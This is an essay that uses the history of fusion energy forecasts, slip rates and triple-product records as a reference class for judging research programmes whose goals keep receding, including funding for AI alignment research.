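# Fusion energy as a reference class for goals that keep receding

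## What fusion research is trying to do

Nuclear fusion merges two light atomic nuclei into a heavier one and releases energy. It powers the Sun and other stars. Fusion research aims to produce controlled fusion on Earth and use the heat to run power stations. Physicists have pursued this since the mid-twentieth century. Their experiments have come much closer to the conditions a power station needs, but nobody has yet built a fusion power station, and the expected date for one keeps moving later.

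Researchers have kept pursuing fusion because its potential benefits are so large. Paz-Soldan writes in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* that a kilogram of fusion fuel holds as much energy as six million kilograms of natural gas, and that a fusion plant would emit no carbon directly, could not melt down and would run whatever the weather. He directs Columbia University's fusion research centre, so he is not a neutral source, though the energy figure follows from the physics of the reaction.

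### The reaction and the heat it needs

Most designs for a fusion plant use two heavy forms of hydrogen as fuel, deuterium and tritium. An ordinary hydrogen nucleus is a single proton; a deuterium nucleus also has one neutron, and a tritium nucleus has two. Deuterium comes from seawater. Tritium is radioactive and very rare in nature, so a plant would have to make its own from lithium.

When a deuterium nucleus and a tritium nucleus fuse, they form a helium nucleus and a neutron, and release 17.6 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy, or about three trillionths of a joule. A plant producing a gigawatt of heat would therefore need about 350 billion billion of these reactions every second.

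The neutron carries 14.1 MeV of the energy and the helium nucleus carries 3.5 MeV (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021, *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*). Much of fusion engineering follows from this split. The neutron has no electric charge, so magnetic fields cannot hold it. It escapes into the surrounding structure, where a plant would collect its energy as heat. The helium nucleus is charged, so a magnetic field can keep it in the fuel, where its collisions help keep the fuel hot. Ignition occurs when this internal heating exceeds all the energy the fuel loses.

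Fusion reactions require extreme heat. Nuclei carry positive charge and repel each other, and the strong nuclear force overcomes that repulsion and binds them only at very short range. In a hot fuel the nuclei move fast enough to come that close. Quantum tunnelling also lets some nuclei through the barrier of repulsion without the energy to go over it, according to Energy Encyclopedia's *Nuclear Fusion Summary*. Deuterium and tritium are the easiest pair to fuse, and even they need more than 100 million degrees, according to EUROfusion's *Fusion conditions*. Designers usually aim for about 150 million, roughly ten times the temperature at the centre of the Sun. Fusion happens at a lower temperature in the Sun because its gravity compresses and holds an enormous mass of fuel, which no machine can do.

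Part of this requirement comes from a short calculation that the British physicist John Lawson made in 1955 and that Wurzel and Hsu set out again. A hot fuel constantly loses energy as X-rays, while the helium nuclei put energy back. For the fuel to keep itself hot, the gain must at least equal the loss:

¼ · f · n² · R(T) · E ≥ C · n² · √T

On the left, n is the density of the fuel, R(T) measures how readily the nuclei fuse at temperature T, E is the energy of one reaction, and f is the fraction of that energy that the helium carries, which is one fifth. The factor of 1/4 comes from an even mix of the two fuels. On the right, C is a constant for the radiation. Density appears squared on both sides and cancels, so below a certain temperature compressing the fuel will not help. Wurzel and Hsu put that threshold at 4.3 keV (thousand electronvolts, the usual unit for such temperatures), or about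 50 million degrees.

That figure assumes perfectly insulated fuel. Real fuel also leaks heat to its surroundings, so the working range is higher. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) puts it at roughly 10 to 30 keV (about 115 to 350 million degrees) for magnetic machines that burn deuterium and tritium.

At such temperatures, electrons come loose from their nuclei and the fuel becomes a plasma, a cloud of separate charged particles. In a magnetic machine this cloud is nearly a million times thinner than air, according to ITER's *FUSION ENERGY* (ITER is the large international fusion experiment under construction in southern France). Because it is so thin, a plasma can be very hot and still hold little heat. The gas in a lit lamp tube reaches 10,000 °C or more, yet a person can touch the glass without harm. If a fusion plasma touches the wall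 of its container, it cools and picks up impurities, and the reactions die away, so something other than a wall has to hold it.

### Two ways of holding the fuel

To produce useful power, fusion fuel must be hot, dense enough for nuclei to collide often, and able to keep its heat long enough for many of them to fuse. Higher density can make up for shorter time, and the reverse, so a thin plasma that stays hot for seconds can do as well as a very dense one that lasts less than a billionth of a second. Neither can make up for too low a temperature, as Wurzel and Hsu warn readers of progress claims. The two main approaches to fusion are at opposite ends of the trade-off between density and time.

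Magnetic confinement holds a thin plasma for a long time. Charged particles spiral along magnetic field lines and do not easily cross them, so a field of the right shape can keep the plasma away from the vessel walls. Researchers have tried many shapes, and three matter most here.

The tokamak is a vessel shaped like a hollow doughnut. Coils make a magnetic field that runs around the ring, and an electric current through the plasma adds a second field at right angles to the first. The combined field twists as it goes round, which stops particles from drifting outwards. Andrei Sakharov and Igor Tamm devised the layout in Moscow in 1951, and it remains the best-performing magnetic design (Windridge, 2018, *Nuclear fusion*). The current also heats the plasma, as it would the wire in a toaster. ITER expects this to bring its plasma to about 10 million °C. Radio waves and beams of fast neutral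 particles have to supply the rest of the heat.

The stellarator is also a ring, but its contorted external coils twist the field on their own, so it can hold plasma without running a large current through it. The mirror is a straight tube with a stronger field at each end, which turns most of the escaping particles back towards the middle.

Inertial confinement uses dense fuel confined for a short time. Powerful lasers heat the outside of a fuel capsule about the size of a peppercorn, the outer layer blasts away, and the recoil crushes the remaining fuel inwards until it fuses. Only the fuel's own inertia holds it together, so the reactions have to happen before it flies apart. The leading machine is the National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Its 192 laser beams heat the inside of a small cavity around the capsule, producing X-rays that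 compress the capsule more evenly than direct laser light would.

### From an experiment to a power station

An experiment that produces fusion is a long way from a plant that sells electricity. Five steps lie along the route:

1. Make the fuel fuse.
2. Get more energy out of the fusion than the heating puts in.
3. Keep that going, for hours on end or shot after shot.
4. Generate more electricity than the whole plant consumes.
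5. Generate it at a price that customers will pay.

Researchers completed the first step decades ago. In the 1990s two tokamaks, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton and the Joint European Torus (JET) in England, ran on deuterium and tritium and produced megawatts of fusion power. In 2023 JET set a record for the fusion energy from a single magnetic confinement experiment, at 69 megajoules (about 19 kilowatt-hours). Heating the plasma took nearly three times as much energy.

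Only NIF has taken the next step, with a shot on 5 December 2022 that released one and a half times the energy the lasers delivered to the target. By April 2025, seven more shots had released more energy than the lasers delivered, the best of them 4.13 times as much. Wurzel and Hsu noted that summer that only the first of the eight shots had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. These ratios leave out the far larger amount of electricity that the lasers draw.

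No magnetic machine has done the same. JET came closest in 1997, when it produced fusion power equal to about two thirds of its heating power. The next serious attempt will probably come from SPARC, a compact tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is assembling in Massachusetts. Shankland (2026), who writes for the company, said in August in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* that the machine would start operating "in coming months". A few weeks earlier, the company's chief executive had said SPARC was about 80 per cent complete and offered no new completion date, according to Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*.

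No machine has yet combined sustained operation with net energy gain. Wendelstein 7-X, a stellarator in Greifswald, Germany, set a world record in 2025 for holding a hot, dense plasma. Jones (2026), in *Collaboration critical as fusion developers push toward MW-scale pilots*, reports that the International Energy Agency counted the record among the year's prominent advances in energy technology. But Wendelstein 7-X does not use tritium and is not meant to produce net energy. NIF does produce net energy, but only in single shots, and it did so eight times in about 28 months. Designs for laser power plants call for several shots every second.

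Net electricity is further off. In the usual plan, heat from the reactor makes steam, which drives a turbine and generator, much as in a coal or nuclear plant. Some of the electricity then has to run the plant's own magnets or lasers, heating, cooling and pumps, and the net electricity is what remains. No fusion machine has produced any. A few machines bypass the steam. In mid-2026 Realta Fusion turned some of the energy of a plasma directly into electricity at a mirror machine in Wisconsin, according to an *Interesting Engineering* article that appears in Brothers Judd Blog's *THAT WAS EASY* (2026). The trial tested one method of generation and was still far short of net output.

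Affordable fusion electricity depends on many things outside plasma physics, such as the cost of materials, the supply of tritium, the hours lost to repairs, and regulation. Wurzel and Hsu treat energy gain as one of several equally important conditions for commercial fusion, alongside economics and public acceptance. They also observe that most private companies have chosen designs with weaker measured results than the tokamak or the laser, because the companies expect those designs to make cheaper or more acceptable plants. The first commercial plants may therefore not use the designs that have the best results so far.

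### Fusion as a reference class

Some of fusion's reputation comes from false claims of success. In March 1951 Juan Perón announced that Argentina had achieved controlled fusion and looked forward to selling energy in bottles. He cancelled the programme a year later, after its results turned out to be fraudulent. In 1958 British scientists claimed fusion in a machine called ZETA, then had to retract the claim. In 1989 two chemists announced fusion at room temperature, and most laboratories that tried to repeat it failed. Forecasts by fusion's supporters did more to shape its reputation. Fumento (2017), who retells these episodes in *State of the Union*, opens by noting that for sixty years supporters had said fusion was thirty years away.

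The label is so well established that the industry now disputes it. In a talk covered by the Los Angeles Times' *The ‘Power Move’* (2026), Joe Paluska, the marketing chief of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, called it a myth and said of fusion, "It's actually two years away". He expected SPARC to be switched on in two years, but SPARC is an experiment and will not sell electricity. Target dates for selling electricity are still changing. In September 2026, Neuhauser reported in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (2026) that Helion, one of the best-funded fusion companies, was hedging on its own date.

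A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to a new one for their outcomes to inform the forecast. A city planning a metro line, for example, can look at how late earlier metro lines opened instead of relying on its engineers' schedule. Using fusion as a reference class means expecting another programme with improving results and a distant goal to slip as fusion has. This inference is only as good as the similarity between the two programmes, and fusion is a single case whose outcome nobody knows yet. Fumento, though a sceptic, points out that powered flight also failed for a long time before it succeeded. A forecaster in 1900 could have classed it with perpetual motion. The strength of the comparison therefore depends heavily on why fusion has taken so long. If the cause was a shortage of money, a well-funded programme need not face the same delays.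 But if fusion's measured results left out the hardest part of the job, a programme with the same omission might well be delayed too, however much money it has.

People who fund ambitious research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, face this kind of judgement. Some of the boldest programmes aim to prove mathematically that a system is safe, or to build an explicit model of the world to check its actions against. Funders have to commit money years before a finished method could exist, with only intermediate results to go on, and fusion shows that such results can improve for decades without bringing the end product within reach. Delay also matters more to them than to an energy ministry, because a fusion plant that arrives thirty years late still makes electricity, but a safety method loses much of its purpose if it arrives after the AI systems it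 was meant for. Yet a funder who treats every slow programme as another fusion will sometimes abandon work that needed only more time or money.

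## What was predicted, and how far the date moved

To judge whether another programme resembles fusion, a forecaster first needs to know how fast fusion's own date has moved. Two numbers describe this. The forecast horizon is the number of years between the day someone makes a prediction and the date they predict. The slip rate is how many years the predicted date moves per calendar year:

slip rate = (new date − old date) ÷ (years between the two predictions)

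In February 1968, *Science News* reported a forecast by the fusion researcher David Rose that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might reach the power grid 20 to 30 years after that. The middle of his range is 1998, a horizon of 30 years. Fifty years later the magazine reprinted the item, and Temming's *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy* gave optimistic estimates that put the first plants on the grid no sooner than 2040. The date had moved 42 years in 50, a slip rate of 0.84, and the horizon had shrunk only from 30 years to 22.

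A programme on schedule has a slip rate of 0, and its horizon shrinks by one year every year. Between 0 and 1, the horizon shrinks more slowly. At 1, the predicted date moves one year later every year, so the horizon stays the same, and above 1 it grows. If the slip rate stays at some value s below 1, a goal predicted to be H years away takes H ÷ (1 − s) years to reach. A 20-year horizon means a wait of 40 years at a slip rate of 0.5 and 200 years at 0.9.

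An ordinary late project also slips, but its horizon keeps shrinking and the work gets done. The National Ignition Facility first aimed to reach ignition in 2010, then in 2012. By 2016 the US Department of Energy was asking whether the machine could ever do it, as Fumento recounts, but it reached ignition in 2022. A receding goal has a slip rate near or above 1 for decades, while people keep working on it and their results improve. An abandoned goal has no date, because nobody is working towards it. An impossible goal, such as a perpetual motion machine, breaks a law of nature. Fusion does not, since machines have already fused fuel. It is harder to tell a late project from a receding goal, because the two can look alike for many years, and in 2016 the National Ignition Facility could have been taken for either.

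### Seventy years of dates

Juan Perón made one of the earliest promises of a fusion plant. His claim of March 1951 rested on the work of Ronald Richter at a secret laboratory on Huemul Island, and in July 1952 he promised a working power plant within eighteen months to two years. By December, according to reports in Physics Today in January 1953, the laboratory had dismissed all 300 of its workers and the government had arrested Richter. Perón had appointed a committee of five, which tried to reproduce Richter's results and rejected them (Physics Today's *More on the value of Ronald Richter’s work*). According to ITER's *Proyecto Huemul*, the episode prompted the American astrophysicist Lyman Spitzer to begin the first serious research into controlled fusion.

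The Indian physicist Homi Bhabha made the first forecast by a leading scientist. In 1955, while chairing a conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, he predicted that scientists would find a way to release fusion energy under control "within the next two decades" (Jacquinot (2009), in *Fifty years in fusion and the way forward*). Reporters took this to mean electricity by 1975, and Bhabha insisted that he was being conservative, according to Time's *The Atomic Future*. But he had predicted only controlled release, and if the megawatts that tokamaks produced in the 1990s count as that, his forecast was about twenty years too early. When reporters at the next conference, three years later, asked him how long it would take now, he answered "Twenty minus two", according to Modern Power Systems. This moved the predicted date from 1975 to 1976, a slip rate of a third.

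Britain's false start came a few months before that second conference. ZETA, a ring-shaped machine at Harwell, ran a heavy current through deuterium gas. The current's magnetic field squeezed the gas into a narrow ring and heated it to about 5 million degrees. In August 1957 the machine began to emit large numbers of neutrons, as it would if deuterium nuclei were fusing. At a press conference in January 1958 John Cockcroft, the head of British nuclear research, first said that nobody had proved where the neutrons came from. When reporters pressed him, he said he was 90 per cent certain that they came from fusion. The next day's papers promised unlimited fuel for millions of years.

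According to ITER's *Sixty years ago*, Spitzer had already objected in print that the reported numbers did not fit the theory, and the Harwell team withdrew the claim within four months. Instabilities in the plasma had accelerated some of the nuclei, which produced neutrons when they hit parts of the machine. A few fast nuclei can produce neutrons this way while the fuel as a whole is far too cold to yield useful power.

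Cockcroft's forecast for power stations was more cautious than the headlines. He thought they would take at least ten years and might take 50, and he called "twenty plus" the most reasonable guess (Time's *Toward H Power*). Edward Teller, who had worked on the American hydrogen bomb, was more pessimistic. He told the 1958 Geneva conference that fusion might not pay before the end of the century, according to Jacquinot.

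Good results from Soviet tokamaks at the end of the 1960s renewed researchers' hopes for fusion. In *Fusion*, Post (1971) predicted the first uses of fusion power in the 1980s, with commercial use well under way by 1990. Richard Post, who worked on mirror machines at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, called himself an optimist and saw "no reason to wait for our grandchildren to finish the job". But he admitted that no decisive experiment had yet shown fusion to be feasible, and he made the dates conditional on growing budgets and five more years of good results.

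The *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980* wrote target dates for fusion into U.S. law. It called for a magnetic machine by 1990 that would heat itself largely by fusion and test components, and for a demonstration plant at the turn of the century that would not have to compete on price. Physics Today reported that year that the Department of Energy had opposed an earlier version of the bill as unrealistically ambitious. As of 2026, neither the machine nor the plant exists.

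Official plans have since moved to the middle of this century. *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (Takeda, Keeley and Managi, 2023) lists several of them alongside other forecasts. The table below compares three of these plans with the earlier predictions and gives a minimum slip rate for predicted dates that have already passed. No plant exists yet, so the true date can be no earlier than 2026, and each of those predictions has slipped at least that far. Post's date of 1990, for instance, has slipped at least 36 years in 55 years.

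| Year | Who | Goal | Predicted date | Horizon (years) | Minimum slip rate by 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Bhabha | Fusion electricity | 1975 | 20 | 0.72 | Time |
| 1958 | Cockcroft | Practical fusion power | About 1978 | 20 | 0.71 | Time |
| 1958 | Teller | Fusion power that pays | 2000 or later | 42 or more | None | Jacquinot |
| 1968 | Rose | Fusion power on the grid | 1993 to 2003 | 25 to 35 | 0.48 (from 1998) | Temming |
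| 1971 | Post | Commercial use in full swing | 1990 | 19 | 0.65 | Post |
| 1980 | US Congress | Demonstration plant | About 2000 | 20 | 0.57 | U.S. Congress |
| 2012 | European fusion programme | Electricity from a demonstration plant | 2050 | 38 | Not yet due | Takeda and colleagues |
| 2021 | US National Academies | Pilot plant | 2040 | 19 | Not yet due | Takeda and colleagues |
| 2022 | Britain's STEP project | Electricity-generating plant | 2040 | 18 | Not yet due | Takeda and colleagues |

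The two American plans come closest to a like-for-like comparison here. In 1980 the date for a first plant was 2000, and in 2021 it was 2040. The date slipped 40 years in 41, a slip rate of 0.98. The change of goal does not explain the slip, because the National Academies' pilot plant is, if anything, more modest than the one Congress asked for.

People remember failed bold predictions better than they remember Teller's warning, so this list of famous forecasts makes the field look more optimistic than it was.

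### The joke about thirty years

Nobody seems to know who first joked that fusion is always thirty years away. Gizmodo's 2026 article *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?* could not identify the origin. It reports only one researcher's memory of hearing the joke in the 1960s and a 1986 conference panel, whose record describes commercial fusion as always seeming to be "25 or 30 years away". Popik's *Nuclear fusion is just 30 years away—and always will be* traces the familiar wording to *Business Week* in 1990, where the physicist Robert Park quoted it as something people had long been saying and added that fusion now seemed to be 60 years away. The form comes from an older joke that Brazil is the country of the future and always will be.

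These first printed versions of the joke appeared around 1990, the date Post had given. The number of years varies: critics in 1996 were joking about 20, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *On Fire for Fusion*, and other versions have 40 or 50. The early horizons of Bhabha, Cockcroft, Post and Congress were all about 20 years, which does not fit the story that supporters always promised fusion in 30.

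### Forty-five publications, 1986 to 2022

Takeda and colleagues collected published estimates of how many years away fusion was. They searched three academic databases for fusion publications containing phrases such as "years away", "always years" and "realistic", and followed up references from what they found. After screening titles, abstracts and then full texts, they kept 45 publications, including magazine articles and government reports as well as journal papers. From each one they took the number of years until fusion, using the midpoint where the source gave a range. They sorted the numbers into two groups, one for a first plant that feeds the grid and one for a first commercial plant, and fitted a straight line and a curve to each.

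In the article's table of results, the straight lines show the horizon falling by 0.25 years per calendar year for a first plant and 0.43 for a commercial plant, which correspond to slip rates of 0.75 and 0.57. (One sentence of the article attaches these slopes to the wrong plants, though the next sentence has them right.) Neither slope is statistically significant. If there were no trend, chance would produce a slope at least this steep about one time in five for the first plant (p = 0.21) and one time in six for the commercial plant (p = 0.17). The lines also make poor forecasts. Extended forwards, they reach zero in about 2106 for the first plant and 2100 for the commercial one, which would put commercial fusion six years before its first demonstration.

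The curves fit better, and both are significant (p = 0.017 and 0.004). The horizon for a commercial plant peaks at 53 years in 2001 and then falls. For a first plant, it peaks at 29.2 years in 2006 and falls to 17.8 by the end of the data. Takeda and colleagues conclude that the joke is "proven wrong, technically speaking", and that progress is accelerating.

Counting back from 2022, the curve puts a first plant 19.3 years away in 1992, 28.3 in 2002, 27.8 in 2012 and 17.8 in 2022. Adding each horizon to its year gives expected dates of about 2011, 2030, 2040 and 2040. The date therefore slipped about 1.9 years per calendar year from 1992 to 2002, just under 1 from 2002 to 2012, and 0 from 2012 to 2022. If that is right, the joke that fusion always stays the same number of years away fit the decade from 2002 to 2012 well, but has been out of date since.

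There are good reasons to doubt the evidence behind these curves. A search for "always years" will find the joke that fusion is always some number of years away, and about 11 of the 26 entries for a commercial plant repeat it. Takeda and colleagues counted these as forecasts because they reasoned that a writer who picks 30 years rather than 50 reveals what they expect. That is hard to accept for a 2011 book they scored as a forecast of 50 years, since the book mentions the idea that fusion is always 50 years away in order to dispel it. The number in the joke falls from 50 to 30 in their sample between 1996 and 2020, so part of the apparent progress is a change in how people tell the joke.

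The jokes account for only part of the pattern, however. Without those 11 entries, the average still rises and then falls, from about 36 years in 1989–1992 to 54 in 1998–2012 and 22 from 2016 onwards, though this is based on only 15 data points.

The recent entries for a first plant have other faults. One is a date for a sustained fusion reaction, not for generating electricity. Two come from private companies' target dates. One of those, scored as 8 years, was a statement that most companies expected no fusion power on any grid until the 2030s at the earliest, so a lower limit was recorded as a prediction. Without those three entries and another repetition of the joke, the seven left from 2020 onwards still average 19 years, so 17.8 is a fair summary of what people were writing.

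These entries are mostly official plans for around 2040. Such plans are partly requests for money, and several describe the same few programmes, so they are not independent judgements. At the early end of the curve, the rise during the 1990s depends on only two entries from before 2004.

A larger problem is that a short horizon has never been a good sign in this field. Bhabha, Post and Congress all expected results in about the same time as the forecasters of 2022, and all of them were wrong. Horizons were short in the 1950s and 1970s, long around 2000, and are short again now, but the data of Takeda and colleagues begin in 1986 and so leave out the earlier optimism. A predicted date that didn't move as it approached would be better evidence of progress, and the dates around 2040 are too recent to have shown that. When Shutaro Takeda, who has co-founded a fusion engineering company, spoke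 to Gizmodo in 2026, he still described fusion as 17.8 years away. He was repeating his 2023 result, not reporting a new survey, but if the field had kept to schedule since 2022, its first plant would by then have been less than 14 years away.

### A horizon as long as the programme is old

Peter Turchi, a plasma physicist with sixty years in the field, recalls that the predicted wait for a fusion reactor grew as the research programmes aged. A reactor was 10 years away when the programmes were 10 years old, 20 years away when they were 20 years old, and so on (Turchi 2022, in *Fusion power’s future*). He thinks a commercially viable reactor could now be more than 50 years away.

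This pattern has a slip rate of 2, meaning that the predicted date moves two years later for each year that passes. If the programme began in 1951, a forecast made in 1971 would put the reactor in 1991, and a forecast made in 1991 would put it in 2031, so the date would move 40 years later in the space of 20 years.

Turchi relies on his memory of briefings and gives no list of forecasts, but some of the written record fits his rule. Post's horizon in 1971 was 19 years. A 1992 article in the sample of Takeda and colleagues puts fusion 40 or 50 years away, when the programme was about 40 years old, and their commercial curve peaks at 53 years, when the programme was about 50. Other forecasts do not fit. Bhabha forecast 20 years when the work had barely begun, and the official horizons of the 2020s are about a quarter of the programme's age. Turchi's rule works best for the three decades up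 to about 2000. Whether it still holds depends on whether his own estimate or the official plans prove more accurate.

Turchi does not think the pattern is permanent or peculiar to fusion. Engineers used to tell the same thirty-year joke about electric propulsion, which hundreds of spacecraft now use. He suggests that early forecasts for any technology rest more on enthusiasm than on evidence, because there is little evidence yet. Electric propulsion got past that stage through frequent tests with quick results, which showed its developers how fast they were improving. Fusion experiments may be too large and expensive for that. Turchi, who is affiliated with the company Compact Fusion Systems, puts his hopes in designs that are small and cheap enough to build and test more often.

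## How progress toward fusion is measured

Physicists measure progress toward fusion by the triple product, which is the density of the plasma times its temperature times the time it keeps its heat. The triple product rose almost a millionfold while the predicted date of a fusion plant kept receding. It comes from an extended version of the energy balance that gave Lawson's minimum temperature.

### From an energy balance to one number

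Lawson's minimum of 4.3 keV left out the heat that leaks from a real plasma. Physicists describe this leak with the energy confinement time, written τ, which is the heat in the plasma divided by the rate at which it leaks. A plasma that holds 10 megajoules and leaks 5 megawatts has a confinement time of two seconds.

A plasma can last far longer than its confinement time if something keeps heating it. The French tokamak Tore Supra kept a plasma going for six and a half minutes, according to ITER, but every tokamak result that Wurzel and Hsu list has a confinement time under one second. They warn that people promoting a design sometimes use the pulse length in place of the confinement time, which makes the result look better than it is.

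Each cubic metre of plasma holds heat equal to 3nT, half of it in the nuclei and half in the electrons, so it leaks heat at a rate of 3nT ÷ τ. A plasma that heats itself must cover this leak as well as the X-rays. With the same symbols as in the earlier balance, the heating by helium nuclei on the left must equal the two losses on the right:

¼ · f · n² · R(T) · E = C · n² · √T + 3 · n · T ÷ τ

Dividing by n and rearranging gives the density times confinement time that ignition requires:

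n · τ = 3 · T ÷ (¼ · f · R(T) · E − C · √T)

This is the Lawson condition. The right-hand side depends only on temperature, so a plasma with half the density can ignite if it keeps its heat twice as long. Wurzel and Hsu find that the requirement is lowest at about 26 keV, where it is 1.6 × 10²⁰ seconds per cubic metre. *Gyrokinetic Simulations for Spherical Tokamak Divertor Design* (2026) derives a similar figure of 1.49 × 10²⁰. *Criteria for the economic viability of fusion power plants* (2026) notes that the condition applies to designs whose densities and times differ by a factor of about ten billion, because it does not depend on how a machine holds its fuel.

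Magnetic machines have a further constraint. A magnetic field can hold only so much pressure, and the pressure of a plasma is proportional to density times temperature. For these machines it therefore makes sense to ask how much pressure they need, and for how long. Multiplying both sides by temperature answers that:

n · T · τ = 3 · T² ÷ (¼ · f · R(T) · E − C · √T)

The left side is the triple product. Between about 10 and 20 keV, R(T) rises roughly as the square of temperature, so the top and bottom of the fraction grow together and the requirement hardly changes. One number is therefore enough to compare machines there. The minimum for ignition is about 3 × 10²¹ keV seconds per cubic metre, at 14 keV. A plasma at that temperature with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre would need a confinement time of about two seconds.

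### From the triple product to energy gain

A machine can produce useful energy without ignition if outside heating makes up the shortfall in the plasma's self-heating. Scientific gain, written Q, is the fusion energy released divided by the heating energy delivered to the plasma. Q depends only on the share of the plasma's energy losses that heating from its own helium covers.

Call that share x. For every unit of energy the plasma loses, helium supplies x and outside heating supplies the remaining 1 − x. Helium carries a fifth of the fusion energy, so the total fusion energy is 5x, and

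Q = 5x ÷ (1 − x)

Q is 1, which physicists call scientific breakeven, when heating from fusion reactions replaces a sixth of the energy the plasma loses. Q is 10 when it replaces two thirds. When it replaces all of the lost energy, the plasma needs no outside heating and has ignited.

At a fixed temperature, the share of the plasma's heat losses that fusion heating replaces is proportional to the triple product, provided the confinement time counts all losses, including X-rays. Breakeven therefore requires a sixth of the triple product needed for ignition. Wurzel and Hsu, who treat X-rays separately, get nearly the same ratio, with 4.6 × 10²⁰ keV·s/m³ for breakeven and 2.9 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³ for ignition.

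The formula also means that most of the gain comes late. A plasma whose triple product is a thousandth of the ignition value has a Q of 0.005, and a tenfold improvement raises Q only to 0.05. Going from breakeven to a gain of 10 takes a fourfold improvement. Decades of growth in the triple product could therefore be real progress towards net energy while producing almost none.

These thresholds assume pure fuel at a uniform temperature. In a real tokamak, the centre is much hotter than the edge, and impurities increase the X-ray losses. Physicists usually quote the triple product at the centre. Wurzel and Hsu put the central value needed for breakeven in a realistic tokamak at about 10²¹, roughly double the ideal figure.

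### The record since 1957

Wurzel and Hsu have collected results from dozens of machines, almost all from peer-reviewed articles. The table gives a selection. ZETA was the British machine behind the false claim of 1958, and the rest are tokamaks. Each of the first seven results in the table was a new high among these machines.

| Year | Machine | Temperature (keV) | Density (10¹⁹ per m³) | Confinement time (s) | Triple product (keV s/m³) |
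|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | ZETA, Britain | 0.09 | 10 | 0.0001 | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1969 | T-3, Soviet Union | 0.3 | 2.25 | 0.003 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1974 | TFR, France | 0.95 | 7.1 | 0.019 | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1978 | Alcator A, US | 0.8 | 150 | 0.02 | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1984 | Alcator C, US | 1.5 | 150 | 0.052 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| 1991 | JET, Europe | 18.6 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 6.1 × 10²⁰ |
| 1995 | TFTR, US | 43 | 6.6 | 0.28 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |
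| 1997 | JET, Europe | 28 | 3.3 | 0.51 | 4.7 × 10²⁰ |
| 1998 | JT-60U, Japan | 16.8 | 4.8 | 0.69 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ |
| 2023 | JET, Europe | 7 | 9 | 0.23 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |

Between 1969 and 1984 the record rose nearly 6,000-fold, doubling about every 14 months. Over the next eleven years it rose less than sevenfold, doubling about every four years. No tokamak has beaten it since February 1995. On these figures the slowdown began in the mid-1980s, although *Unveiling the steady progress toward fusion energy gain* (2021), a summary of Wurzel's work, describes progress as rapid from the 1960s to the 1990s and slower afterwards.

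A forecaster in 1984 who extended the trend of the previous fifteen years would have expected a tokamak to reach the ideal ignition value around 1990, the year Richard Post had given for commercial fusion. The forecast would have been based on good data but would have failed because growth slowed just as the machines approached breakeven. Wurzel and Hsu find the same slowdown in other fusion designs that get this far. They report that people commonly blame the cost of the machines, which by that stage runs to billions of dollars.

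Tokamak research continued while the record triple product stayed flat. Many experiments never tried to maximise the triple product, and JET's later work shows that a useful experiment can have very different aims. In 1997 JET produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating, a gain of 0.67, according to *Hamiltonian Particle Dynamics in Fusion Plasmas* (2026). Wurzel and Hsu count 26 megawatts crossing the vessel wall, which gives a gain of 0.63. Both figures are for the moment of peak output, and the whole shot released about 14 megajoules.

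JET then released 59 megajoules in a single shot in 2021 and 69 megajoules in 2023. Both were energy records, but the gains, averaged over several seconds, were only 0.33 and 0.37. *The Quest for Fusion Energy*, a critical essay in the journal Inference, stresses that JET never matched its 1997 records for peak power and gain. That is true, but Wurzel and Hsu note that the later campaigns were meant to produce long pulses and rehearse conditions for ITER, not to raise the gain. Critics can therefore cite JET's peak power or gain, which fell after 1997, while supporters can cite its energy per shot, which rose.

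Which device holds the record depends on how confinement time is defined. ITER credits Japan's JT-60 with the highest triple product of any device, while the table puts TFTR, at Princeton, ahead of JT-60U, the upgraded JT-60. While a plasma is still warming up, part of the heating power raises its temperature and only the rest replaces losses. The JET and JT-60 teams subtract the first part before calculating the confinement time, which makes the time longer, but the TFTR team did not. Wurzel and Hsu converted every result to the TFTR definition so that breakeven would mean the same thing for each machine. This conversion probably explains why the table disagrees with ITER.

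Records have continued to rise for machines other than tokamaks. Laser fusion passed breakeven in 2022, although its triple products do not compare directly with those of magnetic machines. Private companies have brought some less developed designs to the level tokamaks reached in the 1970s. FuZE, a Zap Energy machine that squeezes plasma with an electric current, reached a triple product of 1.2 × 10¹⁸ in 2022, close to the French tokamak's result of 1974. An earlier machine of the same type reached 3.3 × 10¹⁵ in 2003. The FuZE figure assumes a confinement time of a millionth of a second, an assumption that Wurzel and Hsu say needs more study.

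The next tokamak records should come from SPARC and ITER. Their projected triple products are as high as 6.2 × 10²¹ and 7.4 × 10²¹, about eight and nine times TFTR's.

### From gain to electricity

ITER describes fusion research as less than a factor of ten away from producing the core of a power plant. The projections above support this, but the word "core" matters, because a plant can have a plasma with high scientific gain and still produce no surplus electricity. Plant gain is the electricity a plant generates divided by all the electricity it consumes, so a plant with a gain of 1 generates only enough to run itself.

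Lawson allowed for part of this difference in 1955 by assuming that a plant could turn a third of its heat into electricity. Each unit of energy put into the plasma comes back out along with Q units of fusion energy, so the plant has Q + 1 units of heat. When Q is 2, a third of that heat gives one unit of electricity, equal to the energy put in, and Lawson used a gain above 2 as the criterion for a useful reactor.

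His calculation left out the losses in turning electricity into plasma heating. If a is the fraction of heat that becomes electricity and b the fraction of electricity that reaches the plasma as heating, then

plant gain = a · b · (Q + 1)

Wurzel and Hsu use a similar measure, engineering gain, which counts only the surplus and is therefore lower by 1. They take 0.4 and 0.7 as typical values of a and b for magnetic machines. With a Q of 10, these values give a plant gain of 3.1, but only if the plant uses electricity solely to heat the plasma.

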